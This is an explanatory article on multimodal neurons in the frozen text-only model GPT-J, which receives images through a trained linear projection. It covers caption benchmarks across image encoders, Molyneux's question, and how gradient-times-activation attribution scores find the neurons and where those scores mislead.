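# Multimodal neurons in text-only language models that receive images through a trained projection

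## What does it mean to give an image to a model that has only read text?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Some language models trained only on text can describe photographs once engineers add an image encoder and a projection. The image encoder is a separate network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and the projection is a small trained layer that converts those lists into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model stays frozen, meaning that its weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied such a system and found single neurons inside the language model that activate in response to particular image content,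 such as horses, and make matching words more likely in the output. They called these multimodal neurons, a modality being a type of input such as text, images or sound.

The language model in their system was GPT-J, released in 2021. It is small by present standards, but its weights are public, so anyone can inspect its individual neurons. Its model card on the hosting site Hugging Face lists about 6.05 billion weights in 28 layers. GPT-J was trained to predict the next token across 402 billion tokens of English text.

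### From a photograph to a caption

The image might be a photograph of a cowboy riding a horse. The software resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. One patch might show part of the horse's neck, and another might show only sky.

The patches go into the image encoder, here a network named BEiT. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained it on pictures with no captions or labels. They hid roughly 40 percent of the patches in each picture and had the network predict which of 8,192 visual codes another network had assigned to each hidden patch in the original image. The network can only do this well if its vector for one patch also reflects the patches around it, so the vector for the horse's neck will carry some information about the rest of the animal. The version of BEiT attached to GPT-J outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each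 patch.

GPT-J, however, takes in vectors of 4,096 numbers. For text, it gets them from the embedding, a lookup table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. For images, the projection has to supply vectors of the same length. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) built the projection used here and described it in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. It is a single matrix that multiplies each patch vector, and it has about 4.2 million weights, less than 0.1% of the number in GPT-J. They trained it by feeding in captioned photographs, having the frozen GPT-J predict each caption, and using the errors to adjust only the projection.

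Merullo and colleagues deliberately used only a linear map to connect the image encoder to the language model. A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten the encoder's vector space, but it cannot apply a rule such as "if there is a mane and there are hooves, then horse". They wanted to test whether text models and image models learn to arrange concepts so similarly that a linear map is enough to get from one arrangement to the other. A more complex network could have learned the correspondence by itself, so its success would have revealed less about the two models.

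The projection turns the photograph into 196 vectors, called the image prompt. These vectors take the place of word embeddings, but none of them has to equal the embedding of an actual word. The software then adds the text "A picture of", which is three tokens, so GPT-J receives a sequence of 199 vectors. GPT-J processes them as it would a sentence and produces a probability for each possible next token. The software appends the most probable token and runs the model again to get the next one. Schwettmann and colleagues quote one resulting caption, "A horse and rider". Captions made with BEiT are often vaguer or less accurate than that, though they tend to describe something related to the picture.

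### What happens inside a layer

GPT-J's 28 layers turn the 199 input vectors into a caption. At every position, the model keeps a running vector of 4,096 numbers, which starts as the input vector for that position. Each layer reads the running vector and adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

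In GPT-J a layer makes two additions. If h is the residual stream at some position before the layer, then after it

h_new = h + a + m

where a comes from the attention part of the layer and m from the feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron). Attention copies information between positions, always from earlier ones to later ones. The MLP works on each position separately. In many transformers, the family of networks to which GPT-J belongs, the attention output goes into the stream first and the MLP reads the result. GPT-J computes both from the same h and adds them together, an arrangement that, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a description of a larger model with a similar design, raised training speed by 15 percent.

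The horse is at patch positions early in the sequence, while GPT-J predicts the first word of the caption at the last position, which holds "of". If an MLP writes something horse-related into the residual stream at a patch position, it can affect the caption only if attention in a later layer carries it to a later position. A neuron that fires on a patch is therefore only part of the path from the image to the word.

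The MLP's addition is

m = W_out · GELU(W_in · h)

if one leaves out constant offsets and a rescaling of h that comes first. W_in is a matrix with 16,384 rows, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. Multiplying it by h gives 16,384 single numbers, each of which measures how far h points in the direction of one row. GELU is a fixed function that leaves clearly positive numbers almost unchanged and brings clearly negative ones close to zero: 3 becomes about 2.996, and −3 becomes about −0.004. W_out then turns the 16,384 results back into a vector of 4,096 numbers that can join the stream.

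An MLP neuron is one of those 16,384 hidden units. It owns one row of W_in, its input vector, and one column of W_out, its output vector. With k_i for the input vector of neuron i and v_i for its output vector, the same formula becomes a sum over neurons:

m = Σ_i GELU(k_i · h) v_i

Each neuron compares the stream with its input vector to compute a number, its activation, which determines when it fires. It then multiplies its output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. The output vector points in the same direction every time. GPT-J has 458,752 such neurons across its 28 layers.

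### Keys, values and the words a neuron promotes

The letters k and v stand for key and value. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that an MLP behaves like a memory in which each key matches some pattern in the text so far and each value holds information about which words tend to follow. They tested the claim about keys on a 16-layer language model. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 passages from the training text that activated it most strongly. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns in these passages and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in layer 1 fired on passages ending in the word "substitutes". One in layer 13 fired on passages that ended partway through a time range, and one in layer 16 fired on passages about television shows that had no particular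 word in common.

The second half concerns output vectors, which can be read as words using the same matrix the model uses to produce words. This matrix, called the unembedding, has a row for every token. After the last layer, GPT-J multiplies the residual stream by it to get a score for each token, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Since the stream is a sum of everything the layers have added, one can decode a single neuron by multiplying its output vector alone by the unembedding and listing the tokens with the highest scores. When Schwettmann and colleagues decoded neuron 2019 in layer 14 of GPT-J, the list included "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Neuron 9058 in layer 12 gave "swimming", "fishes" and "water", and they report that it is most active on parts of images that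 contain water.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what a neuron's addition does to a word's probability. Write e_w for the row of the unembedding that belongs to word w, and c_i for the activation of neuron i. Before the final division, the neuron multiplies the probability of w by

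exp(c_i × (e_w · v_i))

The weights fix the term e_w · v_i for each word, and the input sets a single activation c_i that multiplies this term for every word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horse neuron's output vector scores 0.5 with "horse" and 0 with "table". An activation of 3 then multiplies the probability of "horse" relative to "table" by about 4.5, while an activation near zero barely changes it.

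A decoded list is an approximation, because the calculation treats a vector from the middle of the model as though it went straight to the unembedding, when later layers still process it. In the 2020 study, the top word of a neuron's output vector almost never matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger passage in layers 1 to 10. Agreement rose to 3.5 percent in the upper layers, which is low but far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers may not use the same space as the output. The 2022 study used a looser test, whether a neuron's top 30 tokens shared a theme, and the results held across all layers. In GPT-2, an earlier language model, annotators could assign 37 percent of the top tokens to some concept, against 16 percent for random vectors. Decoding therefore captures some real information, but many decoded tokens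 are noise, and a list as clean as the horse neuron's is better than one should expect from a neuron picked at random.

A neuron also rarely acts alone. In the 2020 study, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the top word for the layer's combined output differed from the top word of every individual neuron in it. A good part of the reason for looking at neurons individually is that the combined output is harder to interpret. When Geva and colleagues decoded whole-layer outputs in GPT-2, only 11.8 percent of top tokens fitted a concept once they set aside punctuation and words like "the", compared with 36.7 percent for single neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still starts from the same sum over neurons, and compares the neurons with the features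 extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that researchers train to split a model's activity into readable parts.

### Molyneux's question

All of this evidence concerns text, so it leaves open why a neuron that formed in a text model should respond to a photograph. Schwettmann and colleagues introduce this question through a problem in philosophy. In 1688 the Irish scientist William Molyneux wrote to John Locke about a man born blind who has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. Molyneux asked whether the man, if he gained his sight, could tell which was which by looking alone. Both men thought he could not, because he would have had no experience connecting how a corner feels with how it looks.

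Experiments have not settled Molyneux's question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem* describes a 2011 study by Richard Held and colleagues of five people born blind who gained sight through surgery. They could match shapes by sight alone or by touch alone, but did barely better than chance at recognising by sight something they had only felt. Three of them succeeded a few days later. Schwettmann and colleagues take this as a "no" to Molyneux, while critics reply that the patients' new vision may have been too poor for a fair test. Research on animals suggests a "yes". In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) report hatching chicks in darkness and letting them feel either smooth or bumpy objects for a day. When the chicks first saw light, those that had felt smooth objects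 approached a smooth one significantly more than those that had felt bumpy objects.

Pairing BEiT with GPT-J has the same structure. The language model, GPT-J, was trained without images, and the image encoder, BEiT, was trained without text. Yet the captions show that some information about horses passes from BEiT to GPT-J. The parallel is imperfect because Molyneux asked about first sight, before the man could learn the connection, whereas the projection did learn it, though only from captioned photographs. Held's patients after a few days of seeing are probably a closer comparison. The machine version also lets researchers control where the learning takes place, since the only weights that change are in one matrix.

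GPT-J's text-only training also separates its multimodal neurons from an earlier discovery with the same name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the image encoder of CLIP, a system that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. OpenAI's summary of that work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a "Spider-Man" neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the written word "spider", and the comic-book character. The summary compares this neuron to one in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name. CLIP's neuron is multimodal because it groups pictures of things with pictures of words. It belongs to a vision network that receives only pixels, and its training tied images to language from the start. The GPT-J neurons belong to a text model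 and are called multimodal because they fire on image content and promote words for it.

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J's own layers translate the image into language, rather than the projection. If the projection did the translation, it might turn the horse patches into something close to the embedding of "horse", and neuron 2019 would in effect be responding to a word. But the tokens closest to the projected vectors matched the picture no better than the tokens closest to random vectors did. The researchers looked only at the tokens nearest each vector, so they could have missed image content that the projection passes on in some other form.

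The frozen weights only partly show whether the neurons had this role before GPT-J received images. Neuron 2019 has the same input and output vectors as it had when GPT-J handled only text, so it already promoted horse words. But its firing on pictures of horses depends on what the projection sends it, and training adjusted the projection so that GPT-J would produce the right captions. The trained projection may activate a neuron that already responded to horses in text, or one that used to fire on something else.

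## How well can a frozen language model describe images through a projection?

A neuron for horses can respond to a photograph only if the projection passes on something about horses. Caption quality gives a first measure of how much information about the image the projection passes on. Two systems from 2021 connected images to frozen language models, but both trained much more than a projection, so it is hard to tell how much the language model contributed.

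### Frozen and MAGMA

In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) built a system called Frozen around a language model with 7 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained an image encoder from scratch, along with a linear layer that turned its output into two vectors for the language model. For each captioned photograph, the training procedure worked backward through the fixed layers to calculate how the caption error depended on the two vectors, then used the result to adjust the encoder. The encoder therefore learned to produce whatever made this particular language model write the right caption, without having to learn about images in general.

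After training on captions alone, the system correctly answered 38.2 percent of questions about photographs when given four worked examples in the prompt. A version trained on blacked-out images got 33.3 percent, about five points lower, because a language model, like a person, can often guess the answer without seeing the picture. When the researchers also let the language model's weights change, accuracy fell to 29.2 percent, which they attributed to having far less captioned data than text. On questions that need outside knowledge, such as who invented the airplane, a language model with 400 million weights scored 6.6 percent and one with 7 billion scored 12.6 percent.

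Eichenberg, Black and colleagues (2021), in *MAGMA*, used GPT-J itself. They took the image encoder from CLIP, continued to train it, and inserted adapters, which are small trainable networks, between the parts of GPT-J's layers. An adapter computes

A(h) = h + λ · W_up · ReLU(W_down · h)

where W_down squeezes the vector h into fewer dimensions, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, W_up expands the result again and λ is a scaling factor. GPT-J's own weights stay the same, but its neurons receive different inputs, because the adapters alter the residual stream along the way. A neuron that fired on horses in MAGMA would tell us less about GPT-J than one in a system without adapters.

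The adapters helped only in some arrangements. Captions were scored on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions, using CIDEr, which compares a generated caption with the human ones and gives more weight to words that are informative about the image. The best arrangement scored 46.3 and the worst scored 33.4, compared with 36.7 without adapters.

Adding "A picture of" after the image made a much larger difference, raising the final MAGMA model's CIDEr score on COCO from 7.5 to 57.1. An image prompt can evidently contain a lot of information that the model leaves out when the text doesn't call for a caption, so a low score is weak evidence that the information is missing.

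### One matrix, three encoders

Merullo and colleagues trained only the linear layer, a method they call LiMBeR, for "Linearly Mapping Between Representation spaces". With BEiT as the encoder, this layer is the matrix of 1,024 × 4,096 weights, or about one for every 1,440 in GPT-J. They trained it on Conceptual Captions, a set of about 3 million captioned pictures from the web, for 15,000 steps of 2,048 pictures each, or roughly ten passes through the set. Training took less than two days on 16 graphics processors.

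They repeated this with encoders whose training had involved different amounts of language. BEiT had learned from pictures alone. NF-ResNet-50 had learned to sort pictures into named classes, such as types of dog, so the class names determined which pictures were grouped together. CLIP had learned to match pictures with full captions. As controls, they trained projections for untrained encoders with random weights.

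| Encoder attached to GPT-J | Language in the encoder's training | COCO captions (CIDEr) | COCO captions (CLIPScore) | Questions, four examples (%) | Animals named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image at all | – | – | – | 37.0 | – |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | none | 4.8 | 49.5 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| BEiT, random weights | none | 5.2 | 48.8 | – | – |
| BEiT | none | 22.3 | 63.6 | 31.7 | 13 |
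| NF-ResNet-50 | class labels | 36.2 | 68.9 | 39.2 | 43 |
| BEiT, then trained on classification | class labels | 51.0 | 74.2 | – | – |
| CLIP | captions | 54.9 | 76.2 | 40.3 | 59 |

The random encoders are a useful control because GPT-J writes fluent captions whatever input it receives. A random encoder still gives different vectors for different pictures, and the projection was trained on the same millions of examples, but the captions scored only about 5. So the projection cannot build a description from arbitrary image features, and BEiT's 22.3 and CLIP's 54.9 must depend mostly on how those encoders already represented the picture.

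A correct detail in a caption does not always come from the image. Merullo and colleagues point out that after producing "the beach", GPT-J may well continue with "building a sandcastle", and sometimes the image will contain one. They think the problem is limited, and the low scores of the random encoders support this.

Training more of the system did not consistently improve scores. Merullo and colleagues trained their own MAGMA, with adapters and a trainable CLIP encoder, and it scored 47.5 on COCO, below the 54.9 of a frozen CLIP encoder with a single matrix. NF-ResNet-50 scored about the same whether it was trained on captioning (35.3) or kept frozen (36.2).

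BEiT is well behind CLIP. Merullo and colleagues describe it as "on par" with the other encoders on CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a caption fits a picture, so calling a pond a lake still earns credit. That description seems generous. BEiT improves on the random BEiT by a little over half as much as CLIP does on CLIPScore, and by only about a third as much on CIDEr.

The most informative row in the table is probably the BEiT that received further training on classification. CLIP and NF-ResNet-50 differ from BEiT in design and in the number of vectors they supply (144 for CLIP, 2 for NF-ResNet-50 and 196 for BEiT), so their higher scores could have several causes. The two BEiTs have the same design, number of vectors and projection size, and training on class labels alone raised CIDEr from 22.3 to 51.0. The labels contain no sentences, only information about which differences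 between pictures people mark with different words. That information appears to be most of what plain BEiT lacks.

### Why BEiT did worse than no image

Given four worked examples, GPT-J answered 31.7 percent of questions correctly with BEiT's image prompts and 37.0 percent without images. Merullo and colleagues suggest that BEiT's features do not correspond well to word categories. Their breakdown by question type indicates that this is only part of the explanation. On questions beginning "what sport is", BEiT's prompts raised accuracy from 22 to 36.6 percent, while the random encoder reached 24.9 percent. On those beginning "what animal is", BEiT's prompts raised accuracy from 10.2 to 16.8 percent. The losses came largely from counting and yes-or-no questions. On "how many" questions, accuracy dropped from 33.6 to 18.8 percent.

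CLIP shows the same pattern in a milder form, with 23.3 percent on "how many", although its captions are the best in the table. NF-ResNet-50 lost nothing there. The prompts also differ in length. Four examples and a question include five images, which take up 980 vectors with BEiT, 720 with CLIP and 10 with NF-ResNet-50. The projections were trained on one image at a time, and long runs of image vectors may disrupt the question-and-answer format that GPT-J otherwise follows. Merullo and colleagues say they did not control for prompt length, so this is a guess. Either way, BEiT's score below the blind baseline does not mean that its prompts carry no usable information.

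### Wrong animals

To see what BEiT does pass on, Merullo and colleagues generated captions for about 37,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and counted how often the caption named the right one. The results varied widely between animals, which the averages in the table don't show. With BEiT, GPT-J named horses in 85 percent of horse pictures, zebras in 77 percent and tigers in 75 percent, but giant pandas, raccoons and hamsters in none. BEiT's image prompts therefore convey horses best, and Schwettmann and colleagues found their horse neuron in this same pairing. The scoring was also strict, because it checked captions one word at a time. "Polar bear" probably could not count, and every encoder scored zero on polar bears, Siamese cats and German shepherds.

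The mistakes are informative too. Merullo and colleagues measured how close each wrong answer was with Wu-Palmer similarity, which uses WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. For two words a and b it is

2 × depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

where c is the most specific category that contains both. If, to take invented depths, two animals lie 14 steps down the tree and their paths part at step 12, they score 24/28, or about 0.86. When BEiT's captions named the wrong animal, the average similarity was 0.80, practically the same as for NF-ResNet-50 (0.81) and CLIP (0.80). Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEiT transfers the broad kind of animal even when it misses the exact one.

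This number is weaker support than it looks because all 50 animals are mammals. Any two of them are fairly close in the tree, so picking an animal at random already scores 0.76. The random encoder scored lower, at 0.64, presumably because many of its captions mentioned no animal.

A second measure separates BEiT from chance much more clearly. Each animal in the collection comes with a list of 85 properties, such as stripes, claws or living in the jungle. Merullo and colleagues scored from 0 to 1 how well the properties of the animals in the captions matched those of the animal in the picture. BEiT averaged 0.89, compared with 0.71 for animals picked at random and 0.74 for the random encoder. The average includes captions with the right name, but BEiT produced few of these, and when it named the wrong animal, it usually chose one that looks or lives like the right one. For example, only 4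 percent of its rhinoceros captions included the word "rhinoceros", but the property score for rhinoceroses was 0.81, compared with 0.48 for random animals.

The vagueness seems to start in the encoder. Merullo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the encoders' vectors, without GPT-J, to recognise the objects in COCO photographs. BEiT did worse than NF-ResNet-50 and CLIP here too, though far better than a random encoder, and it beat NF-ResNet-50 on very small, blurry pictures. When they plotted the vectors for the animal pictures, CLIP's and NF-ResNet-50's formed a tight cluster for each animal, while BEiT's grouped most clearly by traits such as habitat and having flippers. A linear map that preserves BEiT's features would therefore convey that an animal lives in the sea more reliably than that it is a dolphin.

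### The same recipe on a much larger model

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026), Lee, O'Neill and colleagues connected a frozen text-only model, GLM-5.2, to the image encoder of Kimi K2.6, another large model. GLM-5.2 has 743 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-J. The projection is a small MLP rather than a single matrix, and has about 50 million weights, or 0.007 percent of GLM-5.2's total.

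The projection started from the one that already connected Kimi's encoder to Kimi's language model, rather than from random weights. Lee and colleagues took the 95,369 tokens that the vocabularies of Kimi's language model and GLM-5.2 share, computed the linear map (plus a constant offset) that best carried Kimi's embeddings onto GLM-5.2's, and merged it into the last layer of the old projection. They then trained the projection in two stages. The first stage used 131,072 conversations about images, with questions and answers written by Kimi-K3, a later model in the same series. The reasoning section of these conversations was empty, and the system learned to skip reasoning. The second stage restored reasoning through reinforcement learning. The system attempted competition mathematics problems that appeared only as images, and training adjusted the projection towards the attempts that earned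 a higher reward. GLM-5.2 and the encoder stayed fixed throughout.

The main test was MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about images from 30 academic subjects. GLM-5.2 answered 56.8 percent correctly with the images and 42.3 percent without them; guessing would score 12.2 percent. The 14.5-point gain is the better measure of what the projection adds, since many questions can be answered from the text alone. A projection trained in the same way for the newer GLM-5.3 added 21 points, from 41.9 to 62.9 percent, under slightly different test settings. On the older MMMU test, images helped most when they contained data that the question did not repeat. Adding images raised GLM-5.2's accuracy in accounting from 36.7 to 56.7 percent but lowered it in art from 63.3 to 56.7 percent.

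Lee and colleagues also trained projections for four sizes of the Qwen3 language model, using the same encoder, data and settings. MMMU-Pro accuracy was 31.9 percent with 4 billion weights, 41.3 with 8 billion, 45.3 with 14 billion and 43.4 with 32 billion. Accuracy without images hardly changed with size. They attribute the improvement almost entirely to the language model, since the projection stayed about the same. Their explanation is plausible up to 14 billion weights, although MMMU-Pro tests reasoning about an image as much as recognising what is in it. On six simpler visual tasks from the BLINK test, scores rose only from 44.4 to 52.6 percent over the whole range. The further jump to GLM-5.2 does not isolate the effect of size, because its training differed in several ways. Each main result also comes from a single run.

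GLM-5.2 did poorly on questions that each involve several images. On eight such tasks in BLINK, it scored 39.6 percent with the images and 37.8 percent without them, where chance is 37.1 percent. It gave no answer that the scoring program could read in 44.5 percent of cases with the images, compared with 1.7 percent without them. All of its training had used single images. Eichenberg and colleagues reported in 2021 that MAGMA, also trained on single images, struggled to reason over several.

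What a frozen language model can do with images depends heavily on what the projection was trained to do. Lee and colleagues trained the projection further on just 1,000 examples of one task, matching points between two pictures, and combined the pictures in each test question into one. Accuracy on that task rose from 26.2 to 56.4 percent without any change to the language model, GLM-5.2. A failure on a visual task is therefore poor evidence that the language model lacks the ability.

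The approach also works for inputs other than photographs. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) attached a point-cloud encoder to Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model. A point cloud is a set of coloured points sampled from the surface of a three-dimensional object. After 16 hours of training only the projection on one graphics processor, the system named objects with about 62 to 64 percent accuracy on a standard test. PointLLM-13B, an earlier system whose makers had also trained the language model, scored about 57 percent. Training Llama's adapters as well for the same 16 hours generally did not improve the results. The encoder had learned from text and images as well as point clouds, so it resembles CLIP more than BEiT.

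### Do good captions mean that the two vector spaces are alike?

Merullo and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that text models and image models arrange concepts in similar ways, with BEiT sharing the coarse arrangement and CLIP the finer one. The controls support part of this interpretation. They indicate that the encoder's features are organised by content and that a linear map can convert that content into a form that affects GPT-J's output correctly. Neither was guaranteed, and BEiT had learned its features without text.

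Similarity in the ordinary sense is a stronger condition than being related by a linear map. If the encoder places horses near zebras and far from buses, GPT-J must too. Merullo and colleagues tested this for ten animals by comparing which pairs are close in each image encoder with which are close in GPT-J when it receives captions about them. The correlation between GPT-J and the image encoders was very low. They are wary of the measure because BEiT and a random encoder also came out suspiciously alike on it, and because it used vectors from the end of GPT-J, whereas the image prompt enters at the beginning. Still, the low correlation is compatible with the good captions, because a linear map can stretch a direction in which horses and zebras barely differ until they are far apart, and flatten one in which they differ a lot. The relevant differences must be present in the encoder, but their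 sizes can be quite unlike those in the language model.

The result from Lee and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They fitted linear maps from Kimi's token embeddings to those of the Qwen3 models, and the best maps left errors of 77 to 89 percent of the embeddings' total squared length. Even between two models trained on text, a linear map does not match the arrangement of words well. The projections that started from this poor fit still trained successfully.

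There may also be many projections that work. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) found that averaging the weights of two projections trained on different captions gave one that performed at least as well as either. They then built a projection without captions or any other information about which picture goes with which word. It shifts and rescales the image vectors so that their average and their spread along the main directions match those of word embeddings. Across seven pairs of models, it reached 96 to 106 percent of the usual score.

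If that held for frozen models, it would undermine the idea that a projection has to find a specific correspondence between image and word concepts. But Gröger and colleagues measured those scores after also training the language model, on 665,000 examples with images. In the same test, projections with random weights reached between 82 and just over 100 percent of the usual score, so the language model can evidently learn to use almost any projection when its weights can change. GPT-J's weights were frozen in LiMBeR, so the projection had to learn the correspondence from captions.

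Caption scores depend only on the output words, so they cannot show whether the projection maps horse pictures to representations GPT-J already uses for horses, or to vectors unlike anything in ordinary text that happen to make GPT-J produce "horse". For this reason, Schwettmann and colleagues, and later Lee and colleagues with GLM-5.2, examined the layers between the projection and the output.

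## How are the neurons that turn image features into words found?

Each of GPT-J's 458,752 MLP neurons computes an activation at each of the 196 patch positions, so a single photograph produces about 90 million activations that might have influenced the caption. Schwettmann and colleagues first estimate how much each activation contributed to one word of the caption, then read the output vectors of the highest-scoring neurons as words.

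### Choosing a word to explain

The search begins with a caption that GPT-J generates from the image prompt followed by the words "A picture of". Each token is the most probable one (temperature 0), so the same photograph always gives the same caption. The target, c, is the first noun in the caption, or the first token of that noun if it spans several.

Schwettmann and colleagues chose the first noun because it comes soon after the image prompt, when GPT-J has written almost no text that could suggest the word without the image. A later noun, such as "sandcastle" after "the beach", is more likely to come from the caption so far.

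This choice of c limits which neurons the search can find. One of the paper's pictures gets the caption "a man surfing on a wave", so c is "man", and a neuron that responds to waves scores highly only if it makes "man" more likely. Because c comes from GPT-J's caption even when the caption is wrong, the search finds the neurons that contributed to the mistake when GPT-J names the wrong animal.

### The attribution score

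Take one neuron at one patch, and let Z be the number that goes into its GELU. Let y_c be the logit of the target word at the step where GPT-J predicts it. The attribution score is

g = Z · ∂y_c/∂Z

The derivative ∂y_c/∂Z measures how fast the logit of the target word would rise if Z rose slightly, including the effects through all the later layers. One backward pass, the same kind of calculation used to train the projection, gives this derivative for every neuron at every patch. Switching off the 90 million activations one at a time would take 90 million runs of the model for a single picture.

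The reason for multiplying the derivative by Z is that the product estimates the effect of ablation. Hold everything else about the picture fixed and write y(Z) for the logit as a function of this one number. Since GELU(0) = 0, setting Z to zero sets the activation to zero, and the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream at that patch. The effect of the neuron is therefore y(Z) − y(0). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve y with its tangent at the actual value of Z:

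y(0) ≈ y(Z) − Z · ∂y/∂Z

Rearranging gives

y(Z) − y(0) ≈ Z · ∂y/∂Z = g

The exact effect is g − ½ Z² · y″(ξ), where y″ is the second derivative and ξ is some point between 0 and Z. The score is exact if the logit is linear in Z, and it becomes less accurate as the relationship curves more or Z moves further from zero.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) had already derived the same product in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, to decide which parts of an image network they could delete. They dropped the remainder largely because it took a lot of computation. They also took the absolute value, because they wanted to keep any part whose removal would change the result in either direction. Schwettmann and colleagues, who call the score "a rough heuristic", keep the sign and rank from the top, so their lists include neurons that appear to support the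 target word and exclude those that suppress it.

### Three neurons with invented numbers

Suppose three neurons at one patch of a horse picture affect the logit of "horse", and the logit changes in exact proportion to each activation. The numbers in the second and fourth columns are invented.

| Neuron | Z | Activation, GELU(Z) | Change in logit per unit of activation | Score g | True effect of the neuron |
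|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.996 | 0.4 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| B | 4 | 4.000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | −1 | −0.159 | 2 | 0.17 | −0.32 |

For neuron A, GELU has a slope of about 1.012 at Z = 3, so the derivative of the logit with respect to Z is 1.012 × 0.4, or about 0.405. Multiplying this by 3 gives an estimate of 1.21. Ablating the neuron would lower the logit by 2.996 × 0.4, or 1.20, so the estimate is about one percent too high.

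Neuron B fires more strongly than A but scores thirty times lower, because later layers barely use its output. This is the advantage of the score over picking the most active neurons, which would favor B.

Neuron C gets a positive score and ranks above B, even though it lowers the logit of "horse" by 0.32. Its activation is slightly negative, so it subtracts a little of its output vector. The score has the wrong sign because of the shape of GELU, which is negative for negative inputs and reaches its minimum near Z = −0.75. To the left of that point, the tangent slopes downward, so extending it to Z = 0 gives a value that is too low.

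### Where the estimate fails

The error for neuron C has a simple form. Writing G for the change in logit per unit of activation, the score works out as

g = (GELU(Z) + Z² φ(Z)) · G

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. If the rest of the network behaves linearly, the true effect is GELU(Z) · G, so the second term is pure error. It is never larger than about 0.29, which it reaches at Z = ±1.41, and it almost vanishes for neurons that fire strongly. It matters for weak or negative values of Z, which are probably common, given how many neurons were inactive on a typical input in the 2020 study by Geva and colleagues.

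Multiplying the activation itself by its own derivative would remove this error without extra computation, since the same backward pass supplies both. An experiment on text models supports this change. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) added the second-order term to estimates of this kind. The correction removed 56 to 67 percent of the error for MLP neurons measured before the activation function. It removed only 2 to 7 percent for neurons measured after it, which they attribute to the activations having a nearly linear effect from that point on. They argue that most of the error in such estimates comes from later parts of the network, but for MLP neurons this result suggests that the neuron's own GELU contributes a good share.

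The later layers are not linear either. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied attribution patching, a method similar to the 2023 score. It estimates the effect of replacing a component's value with its value on a different input, rather than with zero as the 2023 score does. They identified two ways in which attribution patching misses important components.

In the first case, a nonlinear function is flat at the current value but not at the value the intervention would produce. Attention is the usual example. If the last position gives one patch nearly all of its attention, or almost none, a small change hardly shifts the balance, so the derivative is close to zero, but a large change might still shift it a lot. Neurons at image patches depend on attention to affect the caption, so this weakness could well affect the search for multimodal neurons.

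In the second, the effects of a component along different routes nearly cancel. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neuron raises the logit by 1.00 along one route and lowers it by 0.90 along another, for a true effect of 0.10. If the linear estimate overstates the effect along the second route by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which makes the neuron look a tenth as important as it is.

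This matters much more for some tasks than for others. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, Zhang and Wang found average errors of 7 to 69 percent of the full range of effects for the five most important components. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by estimated effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that estimated and measured effects for connections between components correlate weakly (R² = 0.27), and that the estimates are about twice as large.

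Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of the errors on a single prompt share the same sign, and that four components accounted for 80 percent of the total error in one GPT-2 example. They measured the true effects of 256 neurons per layer in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. Some of these neurons were a representative sample, and the rest were those with the largest estimates. They used the typical error in the sample to correct the estimates for the neurons they had not measured. This lowered the overall error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

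None of these studies used GPT-J with image prompts, so they indicate what kinds of error to expect here but not how large the errors are. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate to select the top components, then checking each one with a real intervention. Schwettmann and colleagues ablated top-scoring neurons in groups of up to 6,400, which tests the ranking as a whole but not any single neuron's place in it. The lists are probably also incomplete, because a neuron with a wrongly low score is never selected for testing.

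### Reading the output vectors as words

For each picture, Schwettmann and colleagues decode the 100 highest-scoring neurons and keep each neuron's top ten tokens. The decoding does not use the picture, so a neuron's list is always the same.

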